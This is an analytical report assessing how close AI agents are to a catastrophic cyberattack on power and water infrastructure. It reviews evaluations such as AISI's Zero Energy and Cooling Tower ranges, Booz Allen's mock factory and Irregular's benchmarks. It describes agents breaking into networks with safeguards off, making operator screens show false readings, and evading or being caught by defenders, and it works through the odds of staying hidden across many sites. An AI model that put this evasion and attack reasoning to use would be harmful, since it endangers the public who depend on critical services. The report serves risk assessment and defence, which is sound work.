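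The company's network has three separately managed parts, for ordinary business, administration and research. The agents started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control over the research part. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

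*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Even $429 would buy only a few hours of a security consultant's time. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements had estimated a much higher cost of $5,000 to $10,000 for a full attack chain on Mythos, though for a different task.

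The agents also worked in ways that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Given only an objective, they formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired tools when the standard ones failed. This suggests that they did more than match a network against known weaknesses, which is all one would expect if they had memorised other people's attacks.

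AISI lists many reasons for caution. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the fullest account of them:

- **No one was defending.** Automatic protection ran on the company's computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to alarms.
- **Safeguards were off.** AISI tested the models without the protections that normally make them refuse or block such work.
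- **Some protections were missing.** AISI had to turn off one set of Windows security features because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- **The router had a mistake in its settings.** The agents could reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines at the network's edge.

The router mistake matters most for judging what the agents achieved, because it let them skip getting past the outer machines, which is part of the first step in the attack chain. Zero Energy is therefore better evidence that agents can move through a secured network than that they can get into one. The rest was still not easy, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range.

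The effect of having no defenders is harder to assess. A median run of 15 hours would give a security team on duty time to notice an agent that did something conspicuous. But many companies have no security team working at night, and intruders had been stealing information on and off for months before the December 2025 attack on a large Polish heating plant. Results from AISI's range can't show how often a team would have caught these agents, because the agents had no reason to hide their activity.

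Some other differences from real networks made the test easier, and others made it harder. The simulated company kept everything on its own computers, whereas most organisations rely partly on cloud services. But it also had no real users or old, half-forgotten systems, and intruders often get in through these. AISI adds that the agents could do better with a better harness, more computing power or a person steering them.

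A model that fails about one time in five could still succeed in all twelve runs. Testing on only one network creates more uncertainty, because a model that always succeeds on Zero Energy might fail every time on a network secured differently. GPT-5.5 did much better on The Last Ones than on the Fudan tests.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI had already judged GPT-6 Astra to be unusually dangerous before AISI published these results. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties a model's safeguards to its abilities, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

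1. It can find zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, and develop working exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human help.
2. It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it was. Astra was the first model to get this rating, and OpenAI released it on 3 September with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted.

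GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in part of a web browser. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about old flaws during training, which makes the score less informative. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days while attempting it.

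The more important evidence came from long tests on real software: a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI gave the model a goal, the source code and common research tools, and let up to 64 copies of it work in parallel. Human experts watched for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, the model could break out of the browser and run commands on the computer running it. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked the model to adapt its method to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The model took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

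These results are impressive because browsers and operating systems are among the most carefully defended programs, but they cover only two targets, which is weak evidence for a claim about "many" systems. The model also had the source code, which an attacker would often lack for the software of a bank or an industrial supplier. Lacking it may not be much of an obstacle, since in another benchmark GPT-6 Astra worked out the behaviour of 99.2% of programs without seeing their code, given up to four tries at each.

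OpenAI rated its own product, and a reputation for dangerous ability can be good advertising. But the rating required it to delay parts of Astra's development and release, which puts a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. AISI has since said that the Zero Energy results support the rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The results mainly concern the second condition, for which OpenAI had published less evidence.

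### Irregular's tests on real systems

The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in collaboration with OpenAI and found clearer limits. Its largest test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
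|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty, so human expectations seem to be a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for these models. The "Elite" label may therefore be unreliable too. A model with a 20% chance of solving each of the seven Elite challenges would still fail all of them about 21% of the time, if the results were independent.

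Some of the successes would be useful in an attack on infrastructure. GPT-6 Astra found a zero-day in a widely used database program and an exploit that let it run commands on the server. OpenAI mentions another flaw, in a popular cloud database, that let someone without an account read and change any of the data. An attacker would need that kind of access to corrupt a bank's records, although a bank's main databases should not accept connections from strangers. Other successes were more limited. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers, for example, so the flaw GPT-6 Astra found there would not be enough to take over an ordinary computer.

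In Irregular's simulations of longer attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. Epoch AI reports a score of 29% for Mythos Preview on the same test, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch that results from different companies' models are comparable. Within five months, a newly released model was about twice as successful as Mythos Preview, which had alarmed financial regulators in April.

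GPT-6 Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's tasks that involve evading security measures, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 51%, while all of Irregular's other averages rose. The evasion score comes from few tasks, since the suite contains only 22 in three categories, but it fits the finding at Fudan that agents trigger decoys and leave warning signs. This weakness matters more for an attack on a power grid than for a quick theft, because the attackers would have to stay hidden in many networks until they were ready to strike.

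### How a Critical model can fail on hardened targets

Irregular says that GPT-6 Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI says the model can break into many hardened systems. OpenAI's system card reports both findings, and they are compatible, partly because "hardened" covers a wide range. The browser in OpenAI's test was hardened in that its makers had built in strong protections and switched them on, and Zero Energy in that its designers had followed good practice, although nobody was guarding it. Irregular does not publicly define "fully hardened", but the term clearly means something stricter than an up-to-date commercial product with its normal settings, since GPT-6 Astra broke into several of those.

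The tests also measured different things. OpenAI tested whether the model could succeed at all, so it chose two targets, provided the source code and plenty of time, and ran dozens of copies in parallel. One success on each target was enough. Irregular measured how often the model succeeded across a large and varied set of targets, and the model failed at 62% of them. The results are compatible, because a model can succeed against very hard targets and still fail on most attempts.

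Irregular's results are also three months old, and agents have improved since. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, and could plausibly solve one of the seven Elite challenges.

An agent's failures protect infrastructure less when the attacker has more targets to choose from. Suppose an agent has a 38% chance of breaking into any given company, which is GPT-6 Astra's success rate on FrontierCyber, and that its attempts are independent. An extortionist who tries ten companies and will take any victim has a better than 99% chance of getting into at least one. An attacker who needs to get into three particular companies has about a 5% chance. Causing a large blackout falls between these cases. The attackers could choose among many power plants and substations, but they would have to get into dozens of them, and the ones that matter most to the grid are likely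 to be the best defended.

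## How well can AI agents operate industrial equipment?

An agent that has taken over a power company's office network has completed two of the five steps in the attack chain. It still has to cross into OT, cause an effect there, and keep the effect going while staff try to reverse it. Researchers have tested these later steps less often than break-ins, and companies that sell security products or services ran most of the tests.

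### From a controller to a damaged plant

Suppose an attacker takes over the PLC that controls the pump for a town's water tank and keeps the pump running. If the tank has room for another 1,000 cubic metres, and the pump adds 100 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses, the tank takes ten hours to fill. In that time, an operator may notice the rising level, or a separate switch may cut the power to the pump. If neither happens, the extra water leaves through an overflow pipe until someone turns the pump off by hand, so the attack only wastes water even though the attacker has complete control of the PLC.

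Engineers design plants to fail harmlessly because sensors stick and valves jam even when nobody is attacking. Faster processes need faster protection. For example, a turbine that loses its load can reach a dangerous speed within seconds, before any operator could react, so it has automatic protection that doesn't depend on the normal controls. Hazardous plants usually have several layers of protection. Control loops correct small deviations, alarms alert the operators, a separate safety system shuts the process down, and mechanical devices such as relief valves open when the pressure gets too high, regardless of what the computers are doing. An attacker who wants to cause damage has to defeat every layer that guards against it, or find a kind of damage that no layer covers.

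A clumsy attack is more likely to stop a plant than to wreck it. In 2017, attackers whom the US government later linked to a Russian state research institute installed malware, now known as Triton, in the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The malware caused a fault in the safety controllers, which shut the plant down as designed. Engineers investigating the shutdown found the malware. The attackers were skilled and had prepared for a long time, but they lost their access because of one mistake.

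Stopping a plant can still do harm. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states in the six months to October, causing flooding and loss of pressure. But staff can usually restart an undamaged plant within days.

### What an attacker has to know

The expertise and effort needed to attack industrial systems have long discouraged most hackers. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), experts said that AI is dramatically lowering this barrier. Their claim is plausible for some of the expertise but doubtful for the rest.

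Language models learn from controllers' manuals, and from textbooks and accident reports that explain how pumps, boilers and turbines fail. But these sources don't cover the details of a particular plant, such as which pump a controller runs, what else depends on that pump, or which readings are normal on a cold morning. Some of these details are in drawings and project files on the company's computers, and an agent that stole them could go through them much faster than a person. However, drawings go out of date as engineers modify a plant, and experienced staff know things that nobody has written down.

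The attacker also has to predict how the operators will respond, since they might switch to manual control, call a colleague, or send someone to look at the machine. An attack that needs six hours to ruin a pump fails if a technician notices the problem after two hours and shuts the pump down.

Machinery also gives agents much less feedback than IT does. Engineers chose a plant's sensors to help operate the plant, so the readings may not show whether a bearing is close to cracking. A failed attempt can trigger a shutdown that alerts the staff, and nobody can undo a command that has broken something.

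Assante and Lee describe how human attackers have dealt with this by practising on similar equipment. An AI agent might be able to practise more cheaply on a simulation of the plant that it writes from stolen documents. But the simulation would have to be accurate under the extreme conditions in which machines break, and engineers have the fewest measurements from those conditions to check it against.

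### Analysis and planning

In 2025, AI agents could already do much of the analytical work in industrial security. That October, Dragos held a 48-hour industrial security competition for more than 1,000 teams. Its 34 challenges mainly involved examining recorded network traffic, computer logs and suspicious programs. Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, entered its own agent. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that the agent solved 32 challenges, briefly led the competition after seven hours, and finished sixth. The top three teams each solved 33.

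The company stopped the agent after 24 hours, which probably made little difference to how many challenges it solved. It was then tied on points with the eventual winners, who needed the second day to solve one more challenge. People fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and occasionally guided the agent, which used every official hint.

The paper reports that the agent reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the five best human teams. That average exaggerates the gap, because one of those teams took 20 hours and the fastest was only about ten minutes behind the agent. Even so, matching some of the best teams in the world was a strong result for 2025. The challenges involved no running plant, so they measured whether an agent could understand evidence of an attack.

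Planning an attack is closer to what an attacker needs. In October 2026, the security company Frenos published tests of ten unnamed AI models. The models received information about possible targets, such as software that monitors water treatment, and had to work out the steps to achieve a given objective. The tests included 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*).

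Three of the ten models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%, less than the best foreign open-weight model, at 36.2%. The best American open-weight model scored 5.2%. Whether a model was considered to be at the frontier was therefore a poor predictor of its score. Some models may have scored low because they refused to help, so the figures may understate what they could do for an attacker who got around the refusals.

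The 36.2% may matter more than the 90%, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from an attacker who has downloaded it. An attacker who can recognise a good plan could ask for several and choose the best. But Frenos graded only the plans, and a plan that follows correctly from a description of a plant can still fail because the description leaves out a manual valve or a safety switch. Attackers who can't tell good plans from bad ones would gain the most from AI, but they would discover the flaw only during the attack.

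The harness was also simple. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that a better one could have given the models a greater advantage. The consultancy Booz Allen has similarly argued that models short of the frontier can still cause real harm if they have good harnesses, tools and memory, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveBiz. That seems right for tasks like searching documents and keeping track of a network. If the attacker lacks facts about a plant, a harness can't supply them, though it could help an agent collect them.

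### Simulated plants

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, runs a detailed model of a water treatment plant on behalf of CISA. In summer 2025, its researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on the model plant so that defenders could test their protections. The laboratory estimated that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

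The researchers had given Claude a harness with ready-made tools for acting on the network. When one of these tools failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude switched to another known method, which was resourceful but solved an IT problem rather than an industrial one. The laboratory supplied the plant and the expertise, and the aim was to imitate particular attackers or attacks, so the test provides little evidence about whether Claude could have worked out how to harm a water plant on its own. Anthropic, which sells the model, presented the result as a gain for defenders.

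AISI tested whether agents could manage with less help in Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the newest models in early 2026 completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average and no run got past the third, but they were the first models to complete any steps reliably.

The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested also failed to finish the range. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the IT parts, so the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking OT. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

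The best result rose from three steps to all seven in a few months. Mythos Preview may have become much better at handling industrial systems, but better IT skills probably explain at least part of the jump, since an earlier version had got stuck on IT. The industrial steps may also have been easier than the low scores suggested. If so, IT is now a smaller obstacle, because newer models have solved the much better protected company network in Zero Energy, as AISI found in December.

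Cooling Tower was an easy target in other ways. As on The Last Ones, the agents started with access to the network and faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A mistake that shut down a real plant would end the attack, but on the range AISI could start another run. Success on the range is good evidence that an agent can get from an office network to the controls of a weakly protected site. It is weaker evidence that an agent could complete the fifth step of the attack chain, because no staff were trying to restore normal operation.

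### Booz Allen's factory

Booz Allen's tests went further by using real equipment. The company built a small mock factory in its Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. It divided the network into zones, as real factories do, and isolated it from the outside world. It told the AI models which network address ranges they could work in, but gave them no engineering documents or advice about OT.

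*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective across eight scenarios. They mapped the network, matched devices to known weaknesses, wrote working exploits and reached the systems that run production. In the last test, a model found a robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the control zone.

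How the models handled setbacks is stronger evidence of ability than their speed. In one test, a model tried to change what operators saw on their screens, but it edited the wrong copy of the display and nothing happened. It then found the copy in use and used it to take over the control room's screens. It also found that a single server had open connections to fourteen industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. The model recognised that it could send those controllers real commands while making "the operator screens lie". Stuxnet also relied on false screens, so the model had found an important part of a destructive attack on its own.

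In another test, a model detected unanswered messages from a protective relay, identified the relay as safety-critical, and worked out a possible way to interfere. This goes a little beyond what Claude did in Monterrey, but nobody tested whether the models could predict what would happen to the plant's machinery if the relay stopped working.

Moving a robotic arm also requires less understanding than damaging a plant. An arm is built to move on command, and anyone watching can see at once whether it has moved. To destroy a compressor, the intruder at the Israeli food producer had to drive it into a condition that its designers had tried to prevent.

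The laboratory had defences, but they were probably modest. Pogorelec says that firewalls, separation between zones and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but that the models often found another route. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' ordinary means of communication. One run on Booz Allen's network took 16 minutes, while the fastest on Zero Energy took more than five hours, which suggests that Booz Allen's network was much easier to cross. Many real plants are no better protected, though the most important ones may be.

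Two of the obstacles were in the equipment itself. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a setting on the device kept a model from starting a motor remotely. Such a setting costs little and protects against remote attacks because only someone standing next to the machine can change it.

The models also had to get a person's approval before anything physical happened. Their success is no less impressive for this, because approving a command takes much less skill than devising one, but the tests are less informative about how often the models make mistakes. If a model proposed a wrong command one time in five, the person might catch it, but an attacker running the same model unsupervised would not.

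Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the results. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 industrial security assessments, and ExecutiveBiz describes a new Booz Allen product that uses false signals to lead attacking AI agents away from important systems. The company has also called for enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to show they are ready for such attacks, and these deadlines would bring it customers. It designed the factory, the objectives and the test, so the models' success on all eight objectives partly reflects how hard it chose to make them. The details of what the models did, including their failures, are more persuasive than the perfect score.

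### A controller disabled by mistake

Forescout, which sells security for connected devices, including industrial ones, got a less impressive result on a narrower task: having a model adapt an old exploit for an industrial controller. A person had to steer the model for 8.5 hours, and the work cost $536. The model later disabled the device by mistake.

The need for human guidance matters more than the cost, which is trivial for any serious attacker. Noticing that a model is going wrong with a controller takes some knowledge of controllers, so AI probably saved a specialist time here more than it replaced one. The models in Booz Allen's laboratory needed far less help, but they mostly used default passwords and ordinary commands, which is easier than making an old exploit work.

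Whether disabling a controller helps an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. In the Polish attack of December 2025, the attackers disabled controllers on purpose. For an attacker who only wants to interrupt a service, disabling one by accident may work nearly as well. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected commands that even a failed attack could disrupt essential services. For an attacker who wants to damage a machine, disabling its controller is usually a setback, because the controller no longer accepts commands, the machine may stop safely, and a technician will come to investigate.

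One accident on one device can't show how often models make such mistakes, but it does illustrate a kind of damage that most tests don't measure. An agent that breaks something on a simulated network wastes a run, and the score counts only the runs that worked.

### Has any test measured lasting damage?

The tests measured quite different abilities, so a high score on one can't make up for a missing result on another.

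| Test | What the AI worked on | What it measured | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragos competition, 2025 | Recorded data and programs | Analysis | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work for the agent's maker |
| Pacific Northwest emulation, 2025 | A model water plant | Imitating attacks with ready-made tools | Anthropic sells the AI model |
| Cooling Tower, 2026 | A simulated control system | Reaching and using the controls | None (AISI is a government body) |
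| Frenos, 2026 | Information about targets | Planning | Frenos sells security |
| Booz Allen, 2026 | A laboratory factory | Access and moving equipment | Booz Allen sells security |
| Forescout | One controller | Adapting an exploit | Forescout sells security |

None of these tests measured whether an agent could cause sustained physical harm while safety systems were working and staff were trying to stop it. Booz Allen's test came closest because its models gave commands to real machines, but the aim was to move the equipment, not break it. The Frenos plans might have included damage, but nobody carried them out.

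There is little evidence on whether AI agents can operate industrial equipment, but it is too early to rule it out. Tests could wreck expensive machines, and until recently few agents got far enough into an industrial network for the question to arise. Language models are also good at general engineering knowledge. An agent that can work out an unfamiliar network from its traffic might be able to work out how a boiler operates, given the plant's documents and enough readings.

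There is fairly strong evidence that AI agents can stop industrial equipment. In laboratory tests, they have reached the controls of unfamiliar systems, sent working commands and recovered from their own errors, and many real sites are as weakly protected as the laboratory systems. The evidence on lasting damage comes almost entirely from human attackers, who have rarely caused it.

Researchers could run a better test, without damaging real equipment, on the simulators that power companies and chemical plants already use to train operators. These simulators reproduce the behaviour of a particular plant, including its safety systems and the faults it can develop. An agent could attack the simulated plant while an experienced crew ran it, without the crew knowing when the attack would begin. Researchers could then record how long the plant was out of service and whether the agent had damaged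 anything that would take months to replace.

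## Which gaps still separate AI agents from a catastrophic attack?

In laboratories, AI agents have broken into a secured company network and moved factory equipment. A catastrophic attack would be harder, because the networks would be real and their owners would actively defend them. Progress on one step of the attack chain also helps little while agents still can't complete another.

The table shows grades for six gaps between today's agents and a catastrophic attack. "Closed" means an attacker could count on the best agents to do the task. "Narrowing" means agents have done at least part of it, under easier conditions than an attacker would face. "Open" means there is little evidence that they can do it. The grades apply to the best models with their safeguards off, and most attackers would have to use something weaker.

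| Gap | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Closed | Agents have found zero-days in widely used software |
| Entering defended networks | Narrowing | Agents took over a secured network, but nobody was guarding it |
| Process knowledge | Narrowing | Agents can stop equipment, but have not shown that they can do lasting damage |
| Staying hidden from active defenders | Open | Scores for evasion have barely risen |
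| Acting on many sites at once | Narrowing | Agents can supply the labour, but their ability to coordinate a simultaneous attack is unproven |
| Keeping services down during repairs | Open | None of the main tests measured it |

### How attackers' costs have changed since 2025

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) offer a way to judge which gaps matter. They argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could sharply reduce the time, money and skill an attack requires. Some stages of an attack have always been slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills, and these bottlenecks kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. Making an easy stage easier changes little, but if AI removes a bottleneck, people who could never have managed the attack may now be able to.

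The researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts by attackers to use AI, along with records of past break-ins. They identified seven common types of attack, including phishing (tricking people with fake messages), malware and zero-day attacks. They used the records and experts' estimates to judge which stages take attackers the most time, money and skill, then tested a model on the skills needed for those stages. They compare the method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods, with typical attacks in place of the goods and what those attacks require of the attacker in place of the price.

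Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, with a limit of 30 commands for each. It succeeded 40% of the time on tasks such as avoiding detection, but only 6% of the time on exploiting flaws. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of an approach that had failed. The researchers concluded that the AI of early 2025 mostly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

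Since 2025, AI agents have improved far more at exploiting flaws than at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra can break into heavily defended software, but it did barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's evasion tasks. Exploitation, the stage where the 2025 model was weakest, has therefore become much easier. The comparison with 2025 is rough because the tasks differ, although Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) supplied both sets.

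The framework is less helpful for attacks on physical infrastructure. Its seven attack types mostly describe ways of getting into computers or overloading them, and the techniques it covers for the final stage all involve stealing data. Because it leaves out damage to machinery, it can't show whether AI has made such damage easier to cause. Rodriguez and colleagues also warned that tests of AI were neglecting evasion and persistence (keeping access after a break-in). An attack on many sites depends on both, and researchers still test them much less than break-ins.

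### Flaws, defended networks and unfamiliar plants

Finding security flaws no longer counts as a gap, even though GPT-6 Astra failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges, because an attacker seldom needs a flaw in one particular well-protected program. A power company runs many programs and devices, some of them old and rarely updated, and almost any flaw that leads further into the network is enough.

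Agents' ability to break into defended networks is harder to assess. The agents that took over Zero Energy faced no defenders and could bypass the outer machines, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Agents can probably now break into most organisations with ordinary security, but there is no good evidence on whether they can break into the control centres that matter most to a grid.

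Process knowledge means knowing what a particular plant's equipment does and how it can fail. Agents have shown enough of it to stop machines but not to wreck them. This gap could close quickly, because an agent that learned how to damage one type of turbine could easily share that knowledge with every other copy of itself, whereas each human specialist takes years to train. The copies would still have to find out how each plant uses its turbines.

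### Staying hidden from active defenders

An active defender is a person or program that watches a network for intruders and responds to them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference one makes. An AI agent attacked simulated networks first with no active defender, then with AI defenders that secured the machines, looked for intruders and tried to remove them.

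On two networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker reached every target with no defender present and none against the best defence. On a simulated military intelligence network, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. It did better on a simulated company network, where the defender slowed it to a third of its speed but it still took over more than half as many machines as it had without a defender.

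Detecting an intruder did not always stop the attack. A smaller model defending the company network detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

These results probably overstate how well the defence works. Runs on the smaller networks lasted only an hour, and a patient attacker could wait for days. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller model, and others work for a company that sells cyber ranges, so both companies benefit if customers want AI defenders and livelier tests. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) also describes attacks on networks whose AI defenders had 30 minutes to prepare. All ten runs on a simulated company network still ended in a compromise.

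An attacker stealing data from one company, however, can succeed even if an alarm goes off, provided they get the data out first. Staying hidden matters much more to someone preparing to attack a hundred power companies, because one alarm can warn the rest. Agents do leave signs that defenders can detect. When AISI used agents to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems, its more advanced monitoring flagged repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions and some unexpected traffic.

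### Coordinating attacks on a hundred targets

The constraint on a $100 billion attack on the American grid seems to be operational capacity, the ability to coordinate varied skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. GovAI's central finding is that no single technical step is the bottleneck. Attackers have to work out which sites would bring the grid down together, which is hard because CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* counts more than 7,300 American power plants. They then have to break into each site, prepare an attack that works on its equipment, keep their access secret and strike everywhere at about the same time. This takes hackers, power engineers, programmers and planners, and GovAI thinks the most capable states may already have enough of them.

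GovAI's finding is compatible with grading some technical gaps as open, because it concerns what limits attackers who have people as well as AI, while the grades concern what agents can do. For example, a state with its own power engineers doesn't need an agent that understands turbines.

If one skill were the bottleneck, developers could test each new model for it and restrict any that had it, but a mixture of skills is much harder to test for. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically for it. It adds that AI able to help less skilled attackers cause that much damage would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. It suggests that attacks causing $10 billion of damage may provide more useful thresholds.

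By a rough calculation, preparing attacks on electricity companies serving 100 million people might take about 170 people a year. In one scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the typical target is a regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers. At two people per customer, 100 such companies serve 100 million people. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 may have spent six months studying three companies. At that pace, one team would need almost 17 years to prepare attacks on 100 companies, so finishing within a year would take 17 teams. If each team had ten members, the size of a small criminal syndicate in the same study, that would be about 170 people. Attackers who set off a cascade of failures could need fewer targets, but few organisations other than governments could keep even half that many skilled people working in secret.

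### Would many copies of one agent be enough?

Copies of an agent could do most of this work. One hundred runs on Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total less than $17,000 and could all take place on the same day. Runs against real networks would cost more, but a criminal group could afford many times that sum.

Agents can also divide work and build on each other's results. In one set-up that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested, a lead agent decided how many others to start, and the whole team shared a communication channel, which helped them coordinate across different parts of a network. Agents can also use each other's results without being on the same team. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made against a target.

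Real attacks also show signs of this. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic described in 2025, attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. But spies can gain secrets from each organisation they break into, even if they get into only 5 out of 30. Breaking into 5 out of 30 power companies may not be enough to cause a large blackout.

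Running more copies of a model helps much less when the model lacks a necessary skill or fact. If it misunderstands how a protective relay works, 100 copies will tend to make the same mistake at 100 sites. Human specialists with different training are more likely to catch each other's errors. Attackers could get a similar benefit by combining different models, though models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

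Someone also has to choose the targets, set the time of the attack, and decide whether to go ahead after losing access to some targets. Lead agents already make simpler decisions of this kind within one network, so they may be able to make these too. The published tests from AISI, Irregular and Booz Allen don't show whether they can, because the agents in each test worked on only one network or product at a time.

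Access to the model may be another obstacle. A company that hosts a model has a good chance of noticing 100 copies of it attacking electricity companies. Attackers can avoid this by running open-weight models themselves, but those are weaker. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by a few months, but cautioned that this estimate does not predict whether they will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

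Running many copies of the model would therefore provide the labour and some of the coordination that GovAI's scenario requires, but it would not add knowledge the model lacks or make the operation easier to hide.

### The chance that nobody raises the alarm

Suppose attackers break into 100 networks, and each intrusion has an independent 5% chance of raising the alarm before the attack begins. The chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To have an even chance of raising no alarm, the attackers would have to cut the risk to about 0.7% per network. If they broke into only 30 networks, with a 5% risk at each, the chance of raising no alarm would rise to about 21%.

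A 0.7% risk of detection per network means that an agent would have to stay hidden in more than 99 out of 100 networks throughout the preparations. Agents have not shown anything close to that, although scores on evasion tests can't be converted into a probability of detection in a real network.

Shared software can change the result completely because the intrusions are no longer independent. A method used everywhere may be invisible to all of the defenders or to none. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody can detect the method, and a 10% chance that each network has a 50% chance of detecting it. The average chance of detection is still 5% per network, but the chance that no network detects the attack rises from 0.6% to 90%.

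Attackers might also reach many sites through a few suppliers. If they had to break into only five companies, with a 5% risk of detection at each, they would have about a 77% chance of going undetected. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid Federal Investments Digitization and Supply Chain Strategy* (2026) puts Chinese manufacturers' share of essential grid components, such as inverters, batteries and control systems, at 70 to 90%. That share is spread across many manufacturers and products, so one flaw wouldn't necessarily reach most of the grid. If the attackers relied on one flaw or supplier, a single discovery could also shut them out of every site at once.

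An alarm at one company protects the others only if they hear about it in time. If nobody shares warnings, attackers who face a 5% risk of detection on each of 100 networks lose about 5 of them and can still strike the other 95. If one alarm in ten leads to a warning that reaches everyone before the attack, there is still about a 61% chance that no such warning goes out. Slow sharing can therefore help attackers as much as a tenfold improvement in stealth.

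In practice, sharing has often been slow. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) reports that all of the Ukrainian electricity companies attacked in 2015 had discovered the intruders months earlier, but none reported it or acted on it. A 2017 Council on Foreign Relations memorandum described American efforts to let one company's detection protect the whole industry as at an early stage. S&P Global reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies to deal with flaws before attackers exploit them. This should help with known flaws, but fixing those is a different task from warning 100 companies about an intruder that only one has seen. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* finds that the government needs better coordination and central leadership even for smaller attacks.

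### Speed, intensity and control

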